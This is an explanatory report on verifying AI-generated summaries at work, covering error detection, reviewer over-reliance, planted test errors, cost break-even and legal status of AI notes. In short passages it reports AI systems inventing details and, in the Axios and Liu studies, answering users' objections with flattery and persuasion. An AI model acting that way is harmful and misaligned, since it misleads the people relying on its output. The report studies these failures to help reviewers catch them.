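Detectors can also be set to skip summaries when their confidence is low. When Goswami and Kurra let theirs skip the 11% of summaries where its confidence was lowest, the share of its flags that were correct rose from 71% to 80%. Somebody still has to read the skipped summaries.

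### Blocking, flagging and sending to a person

Software should block a summary automatically only when the check is close to certain, such as when a quotation doesn't appear word for word in the contract, a referenced clause doesn't exist, or a transcript stops halfway through the meeting. It should also block the summary if the checker failed to run, because staff will otherwise assume that a summary without flags has passed.

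A blocked summary can go back to the summariser for another attempt, but only once. If the software keeps rewriting until the checker passes the result, it will end up selecting summaries whose errors the checker can't detect. After a second failure, a person should write the summary or send the reader to the source.

Most other findings should appear as flags beside the claim, with the passage the checker relied on, so that the reader can verify the claim in seconds. Whether readers look at the passage depends on how the product presents the flag, and a confident machine-written explanation can mislead them. The flag should also show whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it.

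A person should check some summaries whatever the detector's score, including those used to decide what the company pays, what it ships, whether something is safe or what happens to an employee. For the supplier call, Lindt should check the price terms and Shah the connectors before the notes go out, even if the software has flagged nothing.

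## Getting staff to check summaries against the source

Telling Lindt and Shah to check the notes of the supplier call does not ensure that they will find the errors. Many companies only tell staff to "review the output", and the usual result is over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output more often than its accuracy justifies. This behaviour often accompanies misplaced trust, which is a belief. But a buyer who distrusts the summariser may still accept its notes unchecked late in the day. Researchers can measure over-reliance by planting errors and counting how many the checker misses.

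### Why an instruction to review fails

AI summaries present errors in the same polished sentences as everything else, without the gaps and question marks that prompt people to check a colleague's rough notes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Invented details can also make a summary more convincing. A clinician interviewed for *Context Collapse* (2026) described an AI that wrote "during the last three days, urine output increased" when it had not increased. The clinician thought such details made the patient's story line up more neatly.

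Checking also uses up the time that the summary saved. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft with figures from company filings. One checks it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who counts only minutes will think the second did better. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) admitted to this trade-off between checking and speed, and one said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless."

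We know how often staff skip the check only from surveys, and the results depend on who asks and how. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council, in which most knew that AI makes mistakes and many said they checked for them. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% of workers surveyed by the CV-writing company Resume Now said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. In the Smallpdf survey, 71% had acted on a summary without checking the original. People probably overstate how carefully they check, so the true figures may be worse. Printing a warning on every summary is unlikely to help much. Chi Vu, a researcher at Boston University, told Scientific American that competing pressures had overridden such a warning in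 one study, though people hadn't exactly ignored it.

Attention also lapses when errors are rare. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error and Lindt reads ten a week, Lindt will see one about every five weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Neither is about summaries, but both suggest that as a summariser improves, staff may get worse at catching its remaining errors.

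Experts miss many errors even when checking is their only task. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings.

Omissions are as hard for people to spot as for automatic checks. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that doctors have to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there. AI reviewers of scientific papers have the same weakness. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

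### The CSIRO experiment

The kind of help people get with checking matters. In March 2026 Irons, Cooper and colleagues, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three kinds. They recruited 162 American adults online and gave them three general-interest articles about threatened animals. For each article, an AI had filled in five fields: the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect.

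On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked the model for "plausible but incorrect answers", then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. For example, where one article described camera traps, the wrong answer was drones with thermal cameras.

Each group of 54 participants got one kind of support. The first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation by a language model, which the instructions described as "a different AI" that would check the answer. In fact the researchers had prompted this model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong.

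| | Machine explanation | Full article | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 86.5% | 71.5% | 64.7% |
| Mean time per correct judgement | 25 seconds | 46 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 80.8% | 85.7% | 83.1% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 60% | about 26% | about 19% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | about 2% | about 9% | about 16% |

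An ideal checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. The last two rows are calculated from the first and third. For the explanation group, the share of wrong answers accepted is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.6. Explanations made people faster, but people who had them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. People with passages caught the most errors, but they also rejected about one correct answer in six.

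The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but that measure can be misleading. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been right about 95% of the time, against 90% for the group given the article and 84% for the group given passages, while still accepting three in five of the errors. A company that scored its checkers on overall accuracy would then choose the support that left staff missing the most errors.

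Participants' trust in the AI that had written the answers rose, but they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the article or the passages. Anyone who asks staff whether they trust the checking tool could therefore miss the effect.

The kind of support hardly mattered for simple answers such as a location, but it did for answers that combined several points, which covered the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions. On these, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be chance. People with passages tended to reject combined answers, and three paragraphs may not contain everything such an answer draws on. One wrong answer about the recommended actions listed feeding stations for predators, which was close to the article's advice,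 along with hunting restrictions and a public campaign, which the article didn't recommend. A summary of a long meeting also has many sentences that combine several points.

Irons and colleagues decided to separate simple from combined answers after the main analysis, so this result is weaker evidence than the rest. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result. They judged answers extracted from short science articles, not company summaries, and could not switch between kinds of support. Shah would probably reject a wrong claim about connectors even if an explanation supported it. The study's explanations were also an extreme case, because the prompt asked for a justification. An explanation that covered the case for and against might do less harm.

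### What careful checkers do differently

A second experiment with planted errors is closer to office work, because people had to write a summary with an AI's help. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people from two universities and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. In one of the three tasks, participants had 15 minutes to summarise a 700-word scientific article with a chatbot. The researchers had given the chatbot 11 errors to include, such as stating that sneezing flushes out "cells" where the article had "particulates", and it kept to them when challenged. They measured over-reliance as the share of the 11 errors that remained in each participant's summary.

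Some people scrolled through the task page and read it before using the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance, either in this task or in a trip-planning one. People who left few errors in their summaries also tended to place the cursor precisely and change single words after pasting. Those who left many scrolled quickly to the top or bottom of the page and pasted long blocks. One of them reported that "after a rough review" the summary was basically consistent with the article.

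In another task, ranking survival equipment, nine people with high over-reliance paused over the chatbot's answer, asked it a question and then accepted its reply. One wrote that "it convinced me" after they discussed their disagreement. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of consultants in which the model similarly responded to objections with flattery and other kinds of persuasion. A reviewer who doubts a claim should therefore open the source, because asking the summariser whether it is sure does not verify the claim.

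These patterns are correlations in a small group, mostly students, working to a tight limit. Careful people may be more likely to read the source first, so forcing everyone to scroll through it wouldn't necessarily make them careful. Still, it's easy to have the review screen open on the source instead of the summary.

### Passages beside each claim

Most products offer numbered citations that open the source. Research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people often don't click such links and engage more with evidence that unfolds on the same page. Unopened citations can also create misplaced trust. In an experiment with a chatbot that analyses data, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants tended to rate statements as more accurate when they came with citations. The researchers had expected citations to lower the ratings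 of wrong statements. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that expand in place, first to show the evidence and then the evidence behind that. Participants who used them wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims.

The review screen should therefore show the passage next to the claim and keep the full source one click away. A few sentences of the source are enough to check a single fact. For a claim that combines several points, such as what the two sides agreed on price, Lindt should read the whole stretch of conversation.

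The software will sometimes pick the wrong passage. *Where did you get that?* (2025) matched each summary sentence to the three source sentences closest in meaning and asked analysts whether these supported it. The passages fully supported only 58.9% of summary sentences for reports about disasters, drawn from social media and news, and 74% or more for news articles and reports about cyberattacks. These summaries were made by copying out key sentences and then rewriting them. Links were less reliable when the model summarised the whole text freely. The work dates from 2023 and used GPT-3.5, so current software should do better, but the problem hasn't gone away. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that most mistakes in the finished reports of an AI research system concerned citations.

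A claim may be true even if its link leads to an irrelevant passage, so the reviewer should search the source and delete the claim only if nothing there supports it. Meeting transcripts are probably more like the messy disaster reports than like news articles, so reviewers of meeting notes should expect to search fairly often.

Layout matters more when a summary covers many documents, such as everything the company has on Reyes's firm. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compared three ways of arranging 60 news articles beside a summary of them: a plain list, groups of similar articles, and a layout that placed the most relevant articles nearest the summary, in the order of the sentences they related to. Eighteen people used all three and did ten tasks with each.

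| | Plain list | Grouped by similarity | Arranged by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks right, out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Total time | 12.25 minutes | 10.68 minutes | 8.24 minutes |

Nearly all the gain came from questions about relevance and coverage, such as which topics the articles discussed and how many articles covered each. The layouts made little difference to finding claims that the articles contradicted, and none to finding claims that they didn't support. A map of the sources therefore mainly helps readers catch omissions. In the researchers' own demonstration, it showed that a summary had skipped a science topic that filled 26 of 60 articles. For the supplier's file, the same view might reveal a cluster of quality complaints missing from the summary.

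All three layouts also displayed a model's verdict on each claim, so we can't tell from the study whether the verdicts misled anyone. The CSIRO result is a good reason to hide them at first. A reviewer should see the claim and the passage, mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and only then see the model's verdict. If the two differ, the reviewer looks again. The CSIRO researchers did not test this order, but it lets the reviewer judge first while still using the software to help with searching.

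Automatic flags need care for the same reason, since a flag marks a claim as suspect and the lack of one implies that the claim is fine. Many flags are false and some errors aren't flagged, so the screen can show the reviewer the flagged claims mixed with some unflagged ones, without marking which are which.

### Named reviewers with time to check

People check more when they expect to answer for the result. Le and Kunz ran six experiments for *When humans stop thinking*, with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. In the first, participants played marketing agency staff who received AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Some were told they were responsible for verifying the posts and would have to submit them to a manager. Those with less responsibility for checking were more inclined to skip it and more likely to approve posts containing errors. A complex task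 combined with a heavy workload made this worse. When people shared a task, those inclined to skip checks became even less willing to do them. Holding people responsible for the outcome, rather than for following a procedure, weakened the tendency to accept errors.

These were role-plays, but they suggest that "the team will review it" is a poor rule. Each summary should name one person to check it, or one person for each part if people split the checking, as Lindt and Shah do for the supplier call. That person should confirm that the claims match the recording, because a ticked "reviewed" box doesn't show that anyone compared them.

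The reviewer should also be on the sender's side. In the survey behind *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), about 19% of respondents described AI shifting work to whoever received its output. One hated getting documents labelled as needing verification by the reader, and saw this as subcontracting the work. If a summary with such a label goes to twelve people, all twelve are expected to check it, and probably none will.

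Human review reduces errors when people have time for it. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, and that clinicians in a simulation needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI draft. At the CSIRO speeds, checking a summary with 20 claims would take about 11 minutes with passages and 15 with the full text. A buyer with ten such summaries a week would need to set aside nearly two hours, even with passages. Without that time, checking falls behind. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes human reviewers becoming the bottleneck as AI tools increase the volume of proposals and reports.

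Lijo's model estimates how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, while a missed one takes someone ten hours to deal with later. Finding it during the check then saves 590 minutes. Checking saves time overall if more than 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%, of summaries contain such an error. If 5% do, which is 5.9 times the threshold, the best time to spend is 5 × ln 5.9, or about nine minutes per summary. A reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% won't check at all. That saves nine minutes per summary, but after counting the time lost to missed errors, the company loses about 16 minutes per summary on average.

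The model assumes one error per summary and steady searching, so its numbers are only a guide. Lijo tested part of it by having an AI reviewer check figures in AI-written briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It is unknown whether people would react as sharply, but a company that has measured its summariser's error rate should tell reviewers that rate in a form they can picture, such as "about one in 20 supplier summaries has a serious error".

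### Planted test errors

If reviewers make few corrections, the summaries may be good or the reviewers may be inattentive. A company can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, recommend that employers introduce random errors and reward workers for vigilance. They see a moral hazard in AI tools, which let people produce work that looks impressive but hides mistakes.

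Suppose the company plants 20 errors in a month of supplier summaries and the reviewers find 14, or 70%. If they also found seven real errors, there were probably about ten (7 ÷ 0.7), so about three got through. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The *EduPanel* results show how much this matters, since a test made of glaring errors will overstate the catch rate. The best errors to plant are like those the company found when it tested the summariser, such as a dropped condition, a swapped speaker or a proposal written up as a decision. About a third should be omissions, made by deleting a sentence.

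The software must plant errors only in a copy awaiting review, tell the reviewer about each one straight after the check, and restore the correct text before anyone else can open it. If a planted false date reached the purchasing system, the test would do more harm than not testing at all.

Testing staff this way could damage trust. They may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and those who fail may fear for their jobs. They could also become more guarded about how they use AI. Many already are. In a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. A reviewer who suspects a planted error in every summary might also waste time looking for it, or dismiss a real error as another test.

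Much depends on how the company runs the tests. Airport security has long added images of fake weapons to X-rays of bags. Screeners know this happens and learn at once whether they caught one. An office can likewise announce the programme, explain why vigilance fades, and report results by team instead of by person. Small samples are too noisy to judge one reviewer, and in the EU, scoring individuals could trigger the rules on monitoring workers. If the catch rate is low, the company should first check whether reviewers have enough time and whether the screen shows them the right passages. Rewarding catches is better than punishing misses, because punishment gives people a reason to hide their mistakes.

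This answer is reasonable but unproven. Armstrong and Shah draw on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, and none of these studies measured how planted errors affect trust among office staff. If a team objects strongly, the company can instead have a second person recheck a random sample of reviewed summaries against their sources. This finds only real errors, but it takes longer and gives staff fewer errors to learn from.

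## Deciding which documents must still be read in full

Even attentive reviewers miss some errors, so a company has to decide where missed errors are acceptable. That depends at least as much on how readers use the summary as on the type of document.

### Finding, refreshing and replacing

People use summaries in three ways. They may want to find or sort documents, for instance to pick out which of 200 supplier letters mention a price rise. They may want to refresh their memory of something they have already read. Or they may read the summary instead of the source and act on it.

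Suppose 5% of the summaries contain a serious error in each of the three cases. When Lindt sorts the letters, a summary that wrongly reports a price rise wastes a few minutes, because Lindt opens the letter before replying and sees the mistake. A summary that leaves out a real price rise does more harm, because Lindt will never open the letter. Such omissions may be acceptable when most of the letters would otherwise have gone unread, but not in a search that has to find everything, such as a search for every customer who bought a recalled part. For that, the company should also run an ordinary keyword search over the full texts.

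Using a summary to refresh your memory of a document you have already read is safer. If Shah read the connector report last week, Shah will probably notice if the summary gives the wrong cause, and may remember a warning that it omits. But memory fades, and someone who read a contract eight months ago is not much more likely to notice errors or omissions in its summary than someone who never read it.

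When people read a summary instead of the source, they see nothing that could correct it, so every serious error in the summary gets into their work unless a reviewer catches it first.

People also sometimes use a summary for a purpose it wasn't made for. Lindt's sorting notes may stay in a shared folder, where a colleague finds them months later and relies on them instead of reading the letters. A line at the top such as "for finding documents only", with a link to each source, makes this less likely.

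### What an undetected error may cost

Suppose staff read summaries instead of 200 documents a month, and 5% of the summaries, or ten, contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors and miss four. Each summary saves 30 minutes of reading but takes 5 minutes to check, so the net saving is 25 minutes per document, or about 83 hours a month. The practice therefore saves time overall only if an undetected error causes less than about 21 hours of extra work on average (83 ÷ 4).

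The number of documents doesn't affect this limit:

Break-even cost of an error = net minutes saved per summary ÷ (error rate × share of errors missed) = 25 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4) = 1,250 minutes

The other inputs affect it a great deal.

| Case | Net hours saved a month | Undetected errors a month | Break-even cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 83 | 4 | 21 hours |
| Nobody checks the summaries | 100 | 10 | 10 hours |
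| Reviewers catch only 30% | 83 | 7 | 12 hours |
| Only 1% of summaries have a serious error | 83 | 0.8 | 104 hours |
| Each summary saves only 15 minutes | 33 | 4 | 8 hours |

In this example, checking takes about 17 hours a month and catches six errors, so it is worth doing if a serious error would waste more than about three hours.

The company must measure the error rate in its own test, and should also run the calculation at the highest rate the test leaves plausible. If the test finds three serious errors in 100 summaries, the limit is about 35 hours at the measured rate of 3%, but only about 12 hours at the highest plausible rate of 8.5%.

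An average is a poor guide when one error in a few hundred could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose staff time costs £40 an hour and a lawsuit over a misread contract costs £200,000, or 5,000 hours of staff time. The summaries save 1,000 hours a year, so one lawsuit wipes out five years of savings. About 240 errors go undetected in that time. If more than one in 240 leads to such a lawsuit, the practice loses money even if the rest are harmless.

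A company can't measure a risk that small by testing, but it can have staff read the risky documents in full. If ten of the 200 are contracts and legal notices, reading them takes about 4 of the 83 hours. The actual time will be longer, because contracts take longer to read than most documents, but it will still cost far less than a £200,000 claim.

### Time saved in government trials

The 30 minutes in the example is an assumption. The best field evidence on both time and errors comes from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which tested a summariser on transcripts of asylum interviews that can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first and 45 in the second, with 15 in each comparison group. People with summaries reviewed transcripts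 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

Technical specialists checked every summary before anyone used it. They removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't grade these faults by severity. The net saving was less than 23 minutes because checking took specialists' time, but the evaluation doesn't report how much.

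A sample of decisions passed quality checks at a similar rate in both groups, but specialists had already removed the faulty 9% of summaries, so this is reassuring only about screened summaries. If the faulty ones had been used, an average of about 4.3 hours of extra work on each would have cancelled out the 23 minutes saved per case (23 ÷ 0.09 = 256 minutes). An appeal against a wrong refusal would take far longer, though not every faulty summary would lead to a wrong decision, because the decision-maker still has the transcript.

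Decision-makers were supposed to use the tool to refresh their memory of a case, and the people interviewed said it replaced no stage of their work and did not influence their decisions. But the evaluation can't show how they saved the 23 minutes. They probably saved some of it by getting back into a case faster, and may have saved some by reading less of the transcript. Some users said they saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript.

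Only 26 people answered the survey after the first pilot, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were six people. All the time figures are self-reported, and the Home Office did not choose the offices to be representative. The tool was still not in operational use in spring 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

Outsiders can't easily check the 9% figure. A March 2026 legal opinion, reported by the immigration law service EIN, criticises the lack of public information about how the Home Office measured accuracy. It also warns that the tools may filter out crucial information and that applicants don't see the output. In June 2026 Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold the requested evaluation material (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

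Trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot cover ordinary office work but provide much less evidence about errors. In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 of about 1,000 licence holders kept a diary for a week. They estimated that Copilot saved 1.6 hours each time they summarised research. The department then counted the time as a loss when people hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This halved the saving to 0.8 hours. The saving on meetings fell from 1.2 hours to 0.7, and on emails from 0.6 to 0.2.

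A company should make the same correction. If nobody would have read a document, summarising it saves no time, though somebody may still learn something useful from the summary.

In the same pilot, 22% of respondents had noticed false or misleading information and 43% had not. These figures can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Some users admitted they might not check output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on that.

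The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 similar staff without it, then adjusted for grade, job and interest in AI. It estimated that users spent 24 fewer minutes a day summarising information and 9 fewer minutes transcribing or summarising meetings. The average saving across eight routine tasks was 19 minutes a day, but only 11 before the adjustment for interest in AI. In an earlier trial, the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 officials received licences. They reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group.

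People estimated their own time savings in all these trials. The DWP survey's figures are also daily totals, so a saving of 30 minutes per document may be optimistic.

The DWP interviews support the distinction between using a summary to refresh your memory of a document and using it to replace reading the document. Users trusted summaries most when they already knew the material and could tell whether the summary matched it. They were warier of summaries of unfamiliar or complex content. For some, checking the summary took as much time as it had saved, and one user thought it would have been better to do the work by hand from the start.

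### How people really read

The break-even calculation assumes that somebody would otherwise read all 200 documents carefully. Defenders of summaries object that people already skim or skip long documents, so the fair comparison is with how people actually read.

Some evidence supports this, mostly about board packs, the papers directors receive before a meeting. Pantelides (2026), in *Effective board reporting*, puts the average pack at 220 pages, up 27% since 2019, while directors still set aside about four hours to read it. Nearly two thirds of the people surveyed were not confident that the board had fully read and digested its pack. According to Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, a director can read up to 30 pages an hour. At that speed, a director could read at most 120 pages in four hours, just over half the average pack.

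These figures call for some caution because Board Intelligence sells software for board papers and employs Pantelides, the four-hour figure is anecdotal, and the survey asked for impressions instead of measuring what anyone had read.

Justice Michael Lee described the same habit in *ASIC v Bekier*, in which Australia's securities regulator sued former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*, he described directors reading what looks central, scanning what seems material and assuming that someone would have highlighted anything truly alarming. Mondaq's *The art and science of company minutes* reports that he also thought no rational person could realistically evaluate every page of such a pack before each meeting.

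People also make mistakes when they read documents themselves. The lawyers in the Vals AI comparison included only half of the expected points in their summaries. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, five people each wrote a comparison of two reports while a researcher watched. The three with Copilot took 12 minutes 37 seconds on average and scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy. The two without it took 41 minutes 34 seconds and scored 2.5. The markers didn't know who had used Copilot, but five people are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

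If people would otherwise skim the documents, summaries add fewer errors, because skimming misses things too, but they also save less time, because skimming is quick. Suppose skimming takes 15 minutes less than careful reading. Each summary then saves 15 minutes, or 10 after checking, which makes 33 hours a month. If skimming already causes two serious misunderstandings a month, the summaries add only two more, and they break even if each extra misunderstanding loses about 17 hours, slightly less than before. If skimming causes four or more, the summaries are better however many hours each misunderstanding loses.

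None of these sources measured how much people miss when they skim, but a company can. It can give a few colleagues some of its test documents and the time they would normally spend on them, ask them to write down what matters, and score their notes against the same list of points it used to score the summaries.

Even where the objection is right about habits, skimming has advantages over relying on a summary. A skimmer knows which pages went unread and can go back to them, whereas a summary doesn't show what it left out. Skimmers also choose where to slow down. Shah, for example, would stop at the word "connector" in a report that a general summariser might treat as routine.

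People who rely on the same summary also miss the same things. If five directors each skipped a random half of the board pack, the chance that all five skipped a particular page would be about 3% (0.5⁵). If they instead rely on one summary that omits the point on that page, all five miss it. The real difference is smaller because directors probably skip the same appendices.

Summaries may also replace careful reading where people still do it. A lawyer who used to read every notice from a regulator might start to rely on the summary because it has been right so far. In that case, the summary should be compared with careful reading.

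Finally, the law may not accept directors' actual reading habits as the standard. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Star directors thought it unreasonable to expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting. Justice Lee criticised this view. Under Australian law a board can and must control the information it receives, and each director's duty of care is personal and can't be delegated. The judge accepted that "principled and transparent" use of new technology could ease the overload, and advised boards to adopt a formal policy on it. But directors must not use AI help as an excuse, as AICD's *AI governance* also reports.

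The ruling covers company directors in one country, but its point about controlling the volume of reading is useful anywhere. If nobody can read a 220-page pack, asking for a shorter one may be better than summarising it, because the people who write the papers know what matters in them.

### Sorting a company's records

The table is a starting point for common records, based on the costs and error patterns above. No study has tested it as a whole. "Read in full" means at least one named person who knows the subject reads the whole source before the company acts. Others can then work from a summary that this person has corrected, unless the law requires them to read the source themselves. The same document can appear in two rows because its use matters as well as its type.

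| Record and use | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of a routine weekly catch-up | Summary suffices | Colleagues will notice most mistakes, and correcting one takes a short message |
| Long email thread that the reader was only copied into | Summary suffices | The reader would probably have skipped it and doesn't have to act on it |
| Old project files, to find the relevant one | Summary suffices | The reader opens the file before using it |
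| Report that the reader studied recently | Summary suffices | The reader's memory exposes many errors and omissions |
| Supplier or customer call about prices, dates or promises | Summary plus check | A dropped condition can cost more than the time saved, and a few clips of the recording will settle it |
| Customer complaints | Summary plus check | Most are routine, but each needs a check for safety problems and for promises that staff made |
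| Internal policy, to answer one question | Summary plus check | The reader needs only the relevant passage, but must see its exceptions |
| Signed contracts, to list renewal dates | Summary plus check | Nobody would reread them all, and staff can compare each date with the quoted clause |
| Appendices to a board paper | Summary plus check | Directors can't study every page, but should verify the figures that a decision depends on |
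| Contract, before signing, enforcing or ending it | Read in full | The exact words decide, and a missing exception is hard to notice |
| Legal claims, formal notices and letters from regulators | Read in full | They are few, and one missed deadline or demand could cost more than years of savings |
| Safety instructions and incident reports | Read in full | A missing warning could injure someone, and nothing in the summary would reveal the gap |
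| Evidence for a grievance or dismissal | Read in full | Someone's job depends on who said what, which summaries often get wrong |
| Forms and declarations that the company signs | Read in full | The signatory vouches for every answer |
| Board paper that asks for a decision | Read in full | Directors have to understand it themselves, and in Australia they can't delegate that duty |

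## Keeping, correcting and disclosing summaries: minutes, privilege and evidence in court

Lindt needs the notes of the supplier call only until Thursday, when the price comes up again, but the notetaker saves them, emails them to everyone on the call and leaves a copy where the company's search tools can find it. A year later a new buyer asks Copilot what the two firms agreed on price and gets the answer that Lindt accepted the offer. If the vendor has deleted the recording and Lindt has changed jobs, the notes may be the only record of the call, although nobody decided that they should be.

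### Four versions of one meeting

A recorded meeting can produce a recording, a transcript, a draft summary and approved notes or minutes. Reyes's request not to fit the remaining March connectors is in the recording and transcript of the supplier call, but it will be in the approved notes only if Shah adds it. If a connector later fails and injures someone, Reyes's firm will want the recording to show that the request was made, and the manufacturer may prefer that only the summary had been kept.

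Approved minutes usually carry more weight than a draft because people who attended have accepted them. In Britain, directors' minutes signed by the chair are evidence of what happened at the meeting, but not conclusive evidence, and a court can also look at other versions.

A court did this in August 2026, in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane*. ATG, an activist investor, had tried to replace the whole board of Empery Digital, a listed company that held Bitcoin. ATG sued after the board refused to put its candidates on the ballot. LAW.co's *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which compares the minutes of an earlier board meeting with an AI transcript of it. At that meeting, the directors adopted a defensive measure to stop any investor from building up a large stake. According to the minutes, they concluded that it would protect stockholders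 while the company carried out its plans. In the AI transcript, the chairman, Ryan Lane, called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position".

Both accounts could be accurate, since the minutes give the board's reason and Lane was one of eight directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery quoted the transcripts when it examined the board's motives, including a remark that the rejection letter "threw [in] the kitchen sink", but they didn't decide the case. ATG won because the company's bylaws did not require the information the board said was missing, and because excluding its candidates was an excessive response. The directors have since asked the Delaware Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, according to Law360's *ATG Hid Alliance In Chancery Proxy Fight, Del. Justices Told*.

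The judge called the exhibit with the kitchen sink remark an AI-generated transcript in one part of the opinion and AI-generated notes in another. A transcript should contain the words people spoke, while notes may contain the software's own wording. The quoted phrases sound like speech, but a company that keeps such files should label them as transcripts or notes.

### Why boards keep minutes short

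Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) explains why minutes are not supposed to be transcripts. A board acts by majority, so one director's remark isn't the board's view. A director may raise an extreme case to test a proposal, and someone reading the transcript years later may mistake it for a firm opinion. People who know that software is capturing every word may also ask fewer awkward questions. Minutes need to show that the directors received a report, discussed it and reached a decision. In the US, that record helps directors rely on the business judgment rule, under which courts generally don't second-guess directors who were informed and acted in good faith.

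Some lawyers also prefer minutes because the board can shape their emphasis. Doug Raymond, a partner at Faegre Drinker, said minutes should be accurate but also have "the emphasis that the board would like", according to ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*. The ATG case suggests that choosing the emphasis helps little when a second record conflicts with it. Courts also compare minutes with other company papers in cases that don't involve AI. Duane Morris' *Another “Minute About Minutes”* (2026) describes Delaware opinions that exposed discrepancies between board minutes and proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before a vote.

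### United States v. Heppner

Companies often hope that privilege will keep sensitive notes out of court. The ruling that has worried them most concerned Bradley Heppner, a former executive of GWG Holdings, whom prosecutors accuse of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. After Heppner received a grand jury subpoena, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers hadn't suggested it. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him, and his lawyers argued that prosecutors should not see them.

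Judge Jed Rakoff, in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), rejected both of the protections they claimed.

- **Attorney-client privilege** covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also had no reason to expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the question of purpose closer, since Heppner said he had wanted to prepare for talks with his lawyers, but still decided it against him.
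- **Work product** protection covers material that lawyers, or people acting for them, prepare for litigation. Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own and that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them.

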